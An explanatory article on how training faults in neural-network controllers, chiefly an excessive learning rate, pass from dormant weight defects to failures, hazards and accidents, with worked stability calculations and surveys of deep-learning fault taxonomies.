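# How a training fault in a neural-network controller, such as an excessive learning rate, becomes a system hazard

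## Faults, failures and hazards, and how a network learns to control

A neural-network controller is a trained network whose outputs steer a machine such as a drone, a car or an aircraft. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts step by step. The learning rate sets the size of each step. If an engineer sets it too high, the weights can come out flawed without anyone noticing, because the network still does well on its tests. Months later, an input may trigger the flaw, causing the network to give a wrong command and the machine to enter a dangerous state, such as a drone sinking towards a crowd or a car drifting across the centre line. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on what else is nearby and on whether something intervenes in time.

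Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures more strictly than ordinary speech does. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. It can lie dormant for a long time and becomes active only when some input makes it produce an error.

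In a controller, the flaw in the weights is the dormant fault. A camera image with the sun low on the horizon may activate it, making some numbers inside the network wrong (the error). If the error carries through to the output, the car gets a bad steering angle (the failure). The error may not reach the output, either because the system contains redundancy, sometimes unplanned, or because it never uses the part of its state that is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues add that most faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce, since only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests activates them. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for exactly the same input, so its failures are easier to reproduce once that input is known, but finding the input is hard.

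The word "error" can be confusing here because in machine learning it also means prediction error, the difference between a network's output and the reference value. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for an industrial working group on certification, follows the dependability usage and adds footnotes wherever "error" means prediction error. A steering network that outputs 2.1 degrees where the reference is 2.0 has a prediction error of 0.1 degrees, which would count as a failure only if the requirements were very tight.

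### The chain repeats at each level

The failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. Avižienis and colleagues include this in their definitions, and they apply the chain from fault to failure to a system's creation as well as its operation. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) gives the example of a programmer who fails to write the correct instruction, which leaves a dormant fault in the software. When an input later triggers the faulty instruction, it produces an error, and if that error reaches the service, the software fails.

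For a neural network, a training run takes the programmer's place. It must produce weights that are good enough for the task. An excessive learning rate is a fault in the training process, and the process fails when it produces poor weights. Those weights are then a dormant fault in the deployed network. When the network fails by issuing a wrong command, that failure is a fault in the whole machine.

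The chain of causes could be traced further back, since the engineer may have taken the learning rate from an older project or had no time to try others. In their 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues write that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion", and that the stopping point depends on who is asking. For a repair shop the fault may be the network, while for the training team it is the learning rate. The paper also describes a class of faults that consists of bad decisions made without malice, often as trade-offs for performance or cost, which people tend to recognise as faults only after something has failed. A badly chosen learning rate fits this class well because no rate looks wrong on its face, and a value that suits one network may ruin another.

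Poor generalisation, meaning poor performance on inputs that were not in the training data, has no settled place in the chain because the chain repeats. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain to trained networks. Limits in the training data or the architecture cause "insufficiencies" in the model, certain inputs make these produce wrong outputs, and a safety-related failure follows if later processing does not compensate. A network that generalises badly has an insufficiency, so poor generalisation roughly corresponds to the fault in the chain. Yet Burton also calls insufficiencies failure modes when explaining how to analyse their causes. Delseny and colleagues define generalisation error as the gap between the best function that the training data allow and the best that the chosen type of model could represent. They distinguish it from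 optimisation error, which is the gap between the function that the training algorithm finds and the best one the data allow.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are describing different levels of the system. When a network scores badly on new data, the training team sees a failure of its training process, while the people who install the network see a component with a fault in it. It is simplest to call poor generalisation a fault in the weights and to say that the network itself fails only when it issues a wrong command.

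### Two definitions of hazard

*Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an online electrotechnical vocabulary, has the same wording and notes that a qualifier can name the expected harm, as in "crushing hazard" or "drowning hazard". Bragg and Habli's *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018) also uses the term this way and gives the example of a canister of high-pressure gas. The gas under pressure is the hazard, a violent rupture is the accident, and a stronger wall or a relief valve lowers the risk.

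The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are in such a state, as is a vehicle too close to an obstacle, though a loss may not follow. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which the designers can control. Whether anybody dies also depends on the position of the nearest city and the direction of the wind, which the designers cannot control.

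The two definitions classify different things as hazards. Under the first, a drone presents a hazard whenever its rotors spin, and no product is free of hazards, as ISO/IEC accept. Even a badly trained network could be called a hazard, since it is a potential source of harm. Leveson and Thomas rule out both. They exclude "aircraft in flight" because aircraft are meant to fly, and "brake failure" because it names a component and so belongs among the causes. But their losses include more than injury and damage, so a satellite unable to collect its scientific data counts as hazardous even though it hurts nobody. The state-based definition is more useful for tracing a training fault, because the analyst must show how a flaw in the weights puts the whole machine into a particular state, rather than just call the flaw a hazard.

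A dangerous state can also arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs deployed. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but it was not in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Conversely, Bragg and Habli point out that a wrong decision by a learning system need not lead to harm.

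With the state-based definition, the terms line up as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training fault | A wrong choice or defect in the training of a network | The engineer sets the rate too high |
| Weight defect | The flaw that a training fault leaves in the deployed weights; dormant until an input brings it out | The network generalises badly to low sun |
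| Failure | An event in which a component or system does not deliver the behaviour required of it | The network commands a swerve to the left |
| Hazard | A state of the whole system that, under unfavourable conditions, leads to harm or loss | The car is in the oncoming lane |
| Accident | The harm or loss itself | The car hits another vehicle |

### Where the chain can break

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults. Avižienis and colleagues describe it as detecting errors and then recovering from them. In a controller, detection and recovery act at different points of the chain. Tests on the ground can detect a weight defect before release, and a monitor can flag a nonsensical command in operation. Detectors also fail, either by raising false alarms or by missing errors.

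Recovery can keep a wrong command from causing an accident. The 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues lists three forms of it: rollback to a saved state, compensation using redundant information, and rollforward to a new state without detected errors. Rollback suits the training team, which can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but not a drone that has just lost 20 metres of height, since nobody can reload its earlier position. An alarm alone would not stop the drone from falling, so it also needs a new safe state and a way to reach it, such as a backup controller that levels it out and lands.

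### What the network takes in, and how it learns

At each moment a controller takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. For a drone, the inputs might be height, tilt, speed and the distance to the next waypoint, and the outputs might be the speeds of its four motors. For a car, the input may be a camera image, and the outputs may be a steering angle and a braking force. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "policy", or control law, for a map from observed states to control actions. The machine acts on the command, its state changes, and the new state supplies the next input. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. A bad command therefore also alters the network's next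 input.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random ones and uses a loss function to measure how badly the network does on the training data, for example the average squared difference between its steering angles and the correct ones. Then it takes a step:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The minus sign therefore moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far they move. For example, a network with a single weight w might have the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. At w = 0 the slope is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. With η = 0.1 the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Each further step brings w closer to 3. With η = 1.1 the first step instead gives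 a weight of 6.6, which is farther from 3 than the starting weight was. Real training repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples.

The finished controller runs on its weights alone and does not use the learning rate. The weights do not record the rate used in training, so anyone who inspects only the deployed network has to look for the consequences of a training fault rather than the fault itself, which is in the training records.

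Engineers test how well the network generalises by keeping part of the data out of training and measuring the loss on it afterwards. They need this test because a network with zero loss on its training data may still do badly on new inputs. Statistical guarantees of generalisation exist, but the National Academies note that they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Held-out data have limits of their own. Burton defines a measured failure rate: take the test inputs that lie within the assumed operating conditions, and count the share on which the system breaks its guarantees. As a proxy for the probability of failure in service, this share presupposes that all inputs are equally likely. It can also miss rare defects. Suppose a defect shows on one input in 10,000. A test on 1,000 independently drawn inputs will miss it altogether about 90 per cent of the time, whereas a controller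 that issues fifty commands a second works through 10,000 inputs in less than three and a half minutes. (Successive inputs resemble each other, so in service the wrong commands would tend to come in bunches, with longer gaps between them.)

Controllers learn in several ways, which differ in where the loss comes from. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples that pair each input with its correct output, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones.

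Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce the commands of an expert, such as a human driver or a slower conventional controller. In its simplest form, it is supervised learning with the expert's commands as the correct outputs.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives rewards or penalties for what follows. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the sum of rewards over time. Each weight update is usually still the learning rate times a gradient, but the gradient is calculated using rewards instead of correct outputs.

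## What an excessive learning rate does to a network

### The limit for one weight

With the loss (w − 3)², a learning rate of 0.1 moved the weight towards its best value and a rate of 1.1 moved it away. The limit between them depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends. Take a single weight w with the loss ½λw². The loss is lowest at w = 0, its slope at any point is λw, and its curvature is λ everywhere. One training step gives

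new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/λ. Above 2/λ, each step carries the weight past the optimum and leaves it farther away than before, so training diverges. (The loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so its limit is η = 1.)

The table shows four learning rates for two weights, one with λ = 10, whose learning-rate limit is 0.2, and one with λ = 0.1. Each weight starts at a distance of 1 from its optimum.

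| η | Factor per step, λ = 10 | Distance after 50 steps | Factor per step, λ = 0.1 | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | almost 0 | 0.985 | 0.47 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.005 | 0.981 | 0.38 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 | 0.979 | 0.35 |

At a learning rate of 0.15, the steep weight overshoots the optimum at each step but approaches it as fast as it does at 0.05. At 0.21, only 5 per cent above the limit, its distance from the optimum grows about 117-fold in 50 steps and its loss nearly 14,000-fold. Divergence on this scale is seldom dangerous, because nobody releases a network whose loss has exploded. The greater safety concern is an excessive rate that still leaves the network looking properly trained.

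The second weight shows why engineers are tempted to raise the rate. A rate of 10, half that weight's limit of 20, would take it to its optimum in one step, but would multiply the steep weight's distance from its own optimum by −99. Because both weights share one rate, the steep weight sets the limit and the shallow one approaches its optimum slowly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) derives the general condition near an optimum, η < 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature in any direction. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, reduces the problem by dividing each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. But it rescales the weights one at a time, so it cannot fully compensate when the steep direction involves many weights at once.

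### Random examples lower the limit

The calculation so far uses the exact gradient, but an estimate from a small batch is noisy. Suppose the network is a single weight w that multiplies an input x, and the correct output is w\*x plus random label noise with variance σ². The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance λ, and each step uses one new example with the loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the noisy label. Averaged over all examples, this loss has curvature λ, so the limit ought to be 2/λ again. Write d for the distance w − w\*. A step gives

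new d = (1 − ηx²)d + ηx × noise

Squaring both sides and averaging gives a rule for V, the average of d². For a Gaussian input the average of x² is λ and the average of x⁴ is 3λ², so

new V = (1 − 2ηλ + 3η²λ²)V + η²λσ²

V stops changing when it reaches

V = ησ² / (2 − 3ηλ)

The weight keeps fluctuating around w\* with this variance, which is finite only if η is below 2/(3λ), a third of the earlier limit. The average of d still shrinks for any rate up to 2/λ, so averaging d over many training runs would hide the problem. With λ = 10 and η = 0.15, for example, the average of d halves in size at each step while the average of d² grows almost fivefold.

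*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) solves this model exactly for any number of inputs (its step size is half of η as defined here). Engineers working on adaptive filters had already derived the stability condition in the 1980s. The formula shows that accuracy suffers even at learning rates well below the stability limit. With λ = 10 and σ = 1, the typical distance from w\* (the square root of V) is 0.08 at η = 0.01, 0.32 at η = 0.05 and 1.14 at η = 0.065, just under the limit of 0.067.

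The factor of 3 comes from the inputs. An example with a large x has a steep loss, so a rate that suits the average example is too high for that one. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) likewise concludes that staying below 2/λmax is necessary but not sufficient. If the gradient noise instead has the same variance s² at every step, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives a variance of ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)) for the wandering, which stays finite for any η below 2/λ.

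Just above 2/(3λ), most runs still stay near w\*, but rare and very large excursions make the variance infinite. Inputs that depend on one another over time, such as successive camera frames, can worsen the problem. *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments* (2026) analyses such a case, in which the variance is infinite at every small fixed rate, although a Gaussian curve still describes the weights closely when the rate is small.

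Larger batches raise the limit. In Valeyre's result, the limit is B/(N + B + 1) times 2/λ for N equally variable inputs and B examples per step. For 100 inputs, that is about 1 per cent of 2/λ with single examples, 24 per cent with batches of 32 and 91 per cent with batches of 1,000. If a few inputs vary much more than the rest, a smaller effective number replaces N. An engineer who cuts the batch size to fit a smaller computer but keeps the old learning rate may therefore have introduced a training fault. Valeyre's model is a single linear neuron that sees each example once, so these percentages do not apply to deep networks, though larger batches probably raise the limit there too.

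The weights keep moving, so the released checkpoint depends partly on chance. Stopping training a few hundred steps earlier would have produced different weights, and very different ones at a high learning rate. Lowering the rate towards the end of training reduces this movement. In the formula, V is close to ησ²/2 when η is small, so cutting the rate tenfold eventually cuts the variance about tenfold.

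*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters for a controller trained by imitation learning. The training loss changed smoothly as the weights moved, but the reward the controller earned when acting on its own jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. For each unit of movement in the weights, the reward could change by at least 20,000, against about 50 for the loss. The two quantities have different units, so their ratio means little, but good and bad controllers did lie very close together. An engineer could not have told from the loss alone which one had been saved.

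### Units that shut off and losses that spike

Most modern networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise, its output and gradient are both zero. If a unit's sums lie between 0.2 and 0.6 across the whole training set, and one large step lowers them all by 0.8, the unit will output zero for every example. It then receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing, and ordinary training cannot switch it back on, even if the learning rate is later reduced.

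A step of that size is plausible. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, points out that Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so a unit's sum can move by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs. Norton trained agents to play Atari games at a learning rate of 0.00025. Their networks began with random, untrained image filters, followed by a trained layer of 64 units with 3,136 inputs each. If the inputs are about 1 in size and all the changes push the same way, one step can shift a sum in this layer by 0.78. In the game Breakout, a median of 75 per cent of the layer's units died, against 27 per cent in the next layer, whose units have only 64 inputs.

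Norton then divided the learning rate of the large layer by 49, the ratio of 3,136 to 64. This kept 36 to 46 of the layer's 64 units alive, compared with 9 to 26 before, but the agents scored lower, possibly because they learned more slowly. In an earlier study by Norton, agents reached expert level at Pong with only 3 to 8 live units, though only after much longer training. The learning rate was also not the main cause of the dead units, since subtracting the average Pong screen from every input left 59 to 63 units alive instead of 3 to 6 at the same rate. Dead units are evidence that something went wrong in training, but only weak evidence that the controller will perform badly.

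*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that researchers use to analyse language models, where very high learning rates overshoot and push more units below zero in a single step. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports a different outcome that may matter more for safety. In small networks with five inputs, raising the learning rate left more units active on only a small part of the data, and training enlarged the weights of the units that remained active. A unit that is inactive on nearly all inputs but strongly active on a few would pass most tests, then distort the output when one of those few inputs arrived. This fits the description of a dormant weight defect, but the experiments did not involve controllers, so the link is an inference.

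Sudden jumps in the loss have another cause. The curvature of the loss changes during training, so a learning rate that was safe at the start can become too high later. If λmax rises to 2.1/η, the distance from the optimum along the steepest direction grows by 10 per cent at each step and the loss rises sharply. In experiments with Adam, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that a spike is likely when the curvature stays above the stability threshold for some time, but not when it crosses the threshold briefly. The loss usually comes down again. A checkpoint that an automatic timer saves during a spike will be poor, but the spike will appear in the training record.

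### When an update spoils the data

In supervised learning, a bad step does not change the training data, so later steps can correct the weights. A reinforcement learning controller collects its own data by acting. After a bad update it acts badly, and the next update has to learn from the results of those actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one large step can move the policy to a region where performance collapses and recovery is slow.

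*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) shows how an oversized update can leave a policy stuck in a simulated auction. Bids above 5 win, while bids below 5 lose and earn exactly zero. The most profitable bids are just above the threshold, so learning moves the policy towards it, and a slightly oversized update then carries the policy below it. REINFORCE, the simplest training method in the study, multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by the reward that followed, so if every reward in the batch is zero, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. A drone rewarded only for touching down on a pad could get stuck in the same way after an update that made it miss the pad every time.

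Each setting was run three times for 500 rounds, starting with bids around 10, well within the winning range. With REINFORCE at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed. At 10⁻⁶, two collapsed early and the third stayed at a low reward. At 10⁻⁵, none reached a useful reward. An actor-critic method, in which a second network estimates future reward, improved substantially at 10⁻⁸ before all three runs collapsed. At 10⁻⁹, it learned slowly, and no run collapsed within the 500 rounds.

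Even these small rates could produce large updates, because the size of an update is the rate times the gradient, and the gradients here could be very large. When Kumar and colleagues capped the size of the update, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run at every setting they tried. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed. In one of them, the second network had ranked losing bids above winning ones, and capping the size of an update does not correct its direction.

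Oversized updates do not always do lasting damage. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to move 512 differently shaped simulated robots. They used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy, and discourages large changes in any one update. When they weakened this restraint, performance stalled. The policy was still changing a great deal between updates, but it was moving back and forth around a good solution instead of approaching it. When they reloaded a stalled checkpoint and strengthened the restraint, learning resumed at once, and performance reached the level of runs that had used the stronger restraint throughout. The walking robots' policy presumably kept receiving a signal that could bring it back, whereas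 a policy that has gone too far in the auction receives no such signal.

Retuning the learning rate could not fix training runs in which the policy changed too much per update. Reinforcement learning therefore has at least two step sizes, one for the weights and one for the policy, and either can be too large. Larger batches of experience allowed larger policy steps, as in Valeyre's model of a single neuron.

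PPO is designed to prevent oversized policy updates, but it does not always succeed. Its clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the change exceeds a threshold, but Beukman and colleagues note that a single large step can go far beyond the threshold before clipping takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO can also fail if the reward estimates are wrong or training reuses old data too often. A low learning rate is not enough either. In experiments on language models, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training without any limit on policy change collapsed even at very small rates. The underlying difficulty for controllers is that slight changes in the weights of a continuous-control policy can change its behaviour disproportionately, as *Moments Matter* (2026) describes.

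### Training at the edge of stability

Networks often train successfully with learning rates at or above 2/λmax, although the preceding analysis suggests staying well below it. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues observed that under gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls on average. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

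A loss with two weights shows how training can survive a learning rate above the stability limit. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, use the loss e^(−x)y². Its curvature in the direction of y is 2e^(−x), which falls as x grows. If training starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1 with a learning rate of 2, the initial curvature is 2 and the limit is 1, so the learning rate is twice the limit. The weight y swings from 0.1 to −0.3, then to 0.88 and −2.0, and the loss climbs from 0.01 to 0.93. But the gradient for x is proportional to y², so larger swings make x grow faster, which lowers the curvature and raises the limit. By the fourth step x is 3.3, the loss has dropped to 0.0007, and the limit has risen to about 28, well above the learning rate.

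In a real network, ordinary training progress tends to increase the curvature while the oscillations reduce it, so the curvature hovers near 2/η. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models this as a feedback loop and reproduces the loss spikes that occur when the curvature first reaches this threshold. At that moment the oscillations are still too small to push the curvature down, so it overshoots the threshold while they grow. The model covers training on the full dataset, not on small batches.

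The feedback can also hide a training fault. On a quadratic loss, an excessive rate reveals itself because training diverges, but a network may adapt to the rate and finish with a respectable loss, even if it has learned something different from what it would have learned at a lower rate. Tarmoun and colleagues prove that in some classification problems, large steps leave errors in certain directions of the weights for as long as training runs, even though the classifier would become ideal in the limit. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, add that the weights in this regime may keep moving indefinitely within a bounded set instead of settling at a point. They therefore derive a bound on the worst generalisation anywhere in that set, which depends on the curvatures in all directions and can't be computed from the largest alone.

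The learning rate at which a network reaches the edge depends on the setup. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards, for 200,000 steps each. At low rates the loss hardly changed. At intermediate rates it fell rapidly and the curvature rose, and at high rates the curvature settled at a value inversely proportional to the rate. Below the edge, different optimisers gave nearly the same results once Lee and Lee allowed for momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step into the next. In its usual form, momentum with a coefficient β multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, a nominal rate of 0.01 therefore moves the weights about as far over time as 0.1 would without momentum. The curves for two other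 architectures had the same three regions but different shapes, so a rate copied from another project may fall in a different region.

### Which examples a high rate favours

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked whether the edge of stability affects all training examples alike. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a learning rate η of 0.01. When the largest curvature of the loss reached the stability limit of 2/η, or 200, they split the run into two copies. One continued at 0.01 and stayed at the edge, while the other continued at 0.005, which raised its limit to 400 and took it off the edge. The copies were identical up to the split, so any later differences must come from the change of rate. They compared the copies at equal values of η times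 the number of steps, and repeated the experiment with five random starts.

The experiment tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, ambiguous images near the boundary between the classes, images altered to lie far from the other class, and mislabelled images. At the edge, the network learned the altered and mislabelled images faster than at the lower rate, and the typical and ambiguous images more slowly. This happens because training at the edge makes progress mainly on examples whose gradients point along the steepest direction. Across the training set, the correlation between an image's distance from the centre of its class and its alignment with that direction was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at it. For cats and dogs, however, the ambiguous images gained the most. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

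Two learning rates could therefore give a controller similar average losses but different behaviour on particular kinds of input. Learning unusual images faster seems desirable when they show a low sun, but not when they are labelled with the wrong steering command. Kwag and colleagues tested robustness to small deliberate changes in the images. The higher rate helped on ambiguous images when these dominated the steepest direction, and hurt when the altered images dominated it. Each test used a single run, and all the networks were image classifiers.

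Other evidence more clearly favours fairly large rates. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) found that, in a network with one input, large rates led to flatter optima and smoother functions, while small rates fitted the training data more closely and tended to overfit. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which a network trained at a large rate learns a weak feature common to many examples, while one trained at a small rate barely learns it. Engineers who lower the rate whenever training becomes unstable may therefore make the network generalise less well.

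Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, which depends on the task. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports test accuracy for a range of learning rates with batches of 128. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 96.8 per cent at 0.001, 98.5 per cent at 0.05 and 97.7 per cent at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, it peaked at 80.7 per cent at 0.01 and dropped to 60.9 per cent at 0.1. The flatness measure kept improving as CIFAR-10 accuracy fell, so a flat optimum does not guarantee a good network. Each figure comes from one run, so the small drop on MNIST may be due to chance, but the large one on CIFAR-10 probably is not.

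High rates can also impair performance specifically on unfamiliar inputs. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that networks trained at too high a learning rate did not reliably acquire the reasoning needed for problems unlike those in training. At lower rates, they first fitted the training data and then began to generalise.

### When a rate is excessive

No single number separates acceptable learning rates from excessive ones. The limit 2/λmax does not, because good networks train at it and noise can spoil the weights well below it. Lavie and colleagues support the rule of thumb "as large as possible but stable", combined with a schedule that raises the rate gradually at the start and lowers it later. But "stable" refers to the training loss, and a controller's training run can be stable in this sense and still end at a checkpoint that steers badly.

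It is more useful to define a learning rate as excessive for a given network, dataset, optimiser, batch size and schedule if a lower rate, with enough steps to finish learning, would reliably give a controller that meets its requirements better. "Reliably" means across several random starts and neighbouring checkpoints, because a single pair of runs may differ by luck. In reinforcement learning, the batch size includes the amount of experience per update, and the comparison must also cover the limit on policy change. An engineer can apply the definition by training, for example, five networks at the planned rate and five at half that rate, then comparing their average and worst performance. This multiplies the computation needed for training, which is presumably why people skip it.

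By this standard, a rate of 0.1 was excessive for the CIFAR-10 network, assuming its one run was typical. The higher rate used for Norton's agents does not count as excessive on present evidence. Most units in their first trained layer died, but the lower rate gave worse scores in the training time allowed. The auction is hard to judge because training was short. The actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁸ collapsed, but those at 10⁻⁹ had not learned enough after 500 rounds to show whether they would have collapsed later.

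## Other training faults and what they cost in performance

The learning rate is one of many choices that can spoil a training run. Much of the later work on such faults uses the categories that Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) set out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 477 discussions on the question site Stack Overflow and 582 bug reports and code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, then asked 21 others whether they had met the same faults. They found 375 instances of 92 types of fault, which they sorted into five categories: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming library.

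Training is the largest category in the survey, covering seven of the fifteen groups of faults. About four times as many of its instances came from the interviews as from the online material. Humbatova and colleagues expected this, because people can seldom solve a training problem by posting a question about it. Anyone who counts public bug reports will therefore underestimate training faults.

Developers most often reported wrong settings for the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). One interviewee recalled accuracy changing by up to 10 to 15 per cent when the learning rate changed by one or two orders of magnitude. This account does not specify the task or whether the rate had gone up or down. An ordinary test would probably reveal a drop in accuracy of that size.

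Developers in the survey reported how serious each group of faults was and how much effort the faults took to find and fix. The percentages in the last two columns are based only on developers who had encountered the fault.

| Group of faults | Had met it | Called it critical | Needed high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 86% | 11% | 44% |
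| Preprocessing of training data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Training process, such as memory use | 68% | 46% | 54% |
| Wrong shape of data arrays | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| Choice of training algorithm | 57% | 0% | 8% |

The figures are rough because there were only 21 respondents, and the 11 per cent for settings represents two people. The developers also judged for themselves whether a problem was "critical", and probably few of them were thinking of a moving machine.

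### Faults that finish quietly

Some faults stop the program. If a network expects twelve sensor readings and receives eleven, training usually ends with an error message and produces no controller. This wastes time but endangers nobody, and none of the developers who had encountered wrongly shaped data said that fixing it took high effort. Other faults let training finish normally but produce a worse network. One interviewee had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong position, called it a "silent bug", and still did not understand how the program had run.

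Training for too few or too many epochs can cause faults that are easy to miss. Suppose one in 500 training examples for a drone shows a strong gust. Rare examples contribute little to the average gradient, so after too few epochs the drone may hover well in calm air but respond weakly to gusts. After too many, the network may memorise the gusts in the recordings and handle new ones worse. Engineers usually guard against this by stopping training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

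A wrong loss function trains the network toward the wrong behaviour. For example, suppose a car learns to pass an obstacle in the middle of the road from human drivers, half of whom steer 10 degrees left and half 10 degrees right. If the network always steers right, its average squared error is 200, because it is correct half the time and 20 degrees off otherwise. If it steers straight ahead, it is always 10 degrees off and the average is only 100. Training on squared error therefore favours driving into the obstacle, and changing the learning rate won't fix that.

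Preprocessing can differ between training and use. Suppose the training code divides a drone's height in metres by 100, but the flight software passes on the height undivided. At 20 metres the network receives 20 instead of 0.2, which in training would have meant 2,000 metres, and it may command a steep descent. The weights are sound, but the code around them is defective. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the defect if the training code preprocesses that data too. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a real mismatch that a test did expose. A programmer training a network to read handwritten digits had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and the suggested correction raised it to 95 per cent.

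Wrong labels do the most harm when they are all wrong in the same way. With plenty of data, random mistakes in steering angles tend to average out. But if a recording pairs each camera image with the steering angle from 0.3 seconds earlier, the network learns to turn 0.3 seconds late, which is 6 metres at 20 metres per second. Held-out data from the same recording has the same lag, so the prediction error stays small. Twelve of the thirteen instances of wrong labels in the 2019 taxonomy came from interviews.

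Missing operating conditions are harder to notice, because every item in the dataset may be correct. A car trained only on dry daytime roads can score well on held-out data from such roads and still fail at night. To find the gap, somebody has to compare the data with a list of the conditions the car will drive in. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with altered copies of existing images. One interviewee said this had improved a network's performance in low light, while another warned that it could cause overfitting.

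### Faults peculiar to reinforcement learning

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues extended the taxonomy to reinforcement learning. They extracted 27 faults that occur only in reinforcement learning programs from 761 posts and issues, and sorted them into eleven types. These types concern how the program interacts with its environment, how it explores, how it updates its networks, and its output layer. The taxonomy classifies an unsuitable learning rate as a wrong update rule.

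In a survey of 19 developers, 63 per cent had met missing exploration and rated it both major and hard to fix, a higher share than for any other type of fault. In one example, a program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart got stuck at a low reward because it always chose the action its network currently scored highest and never tried others. Another fault is failing to recognise the end of an episode. If a simulator keeps giving reward after a drone has crashed, for instance, the drone may learn that crashing does little to reduce its reward.

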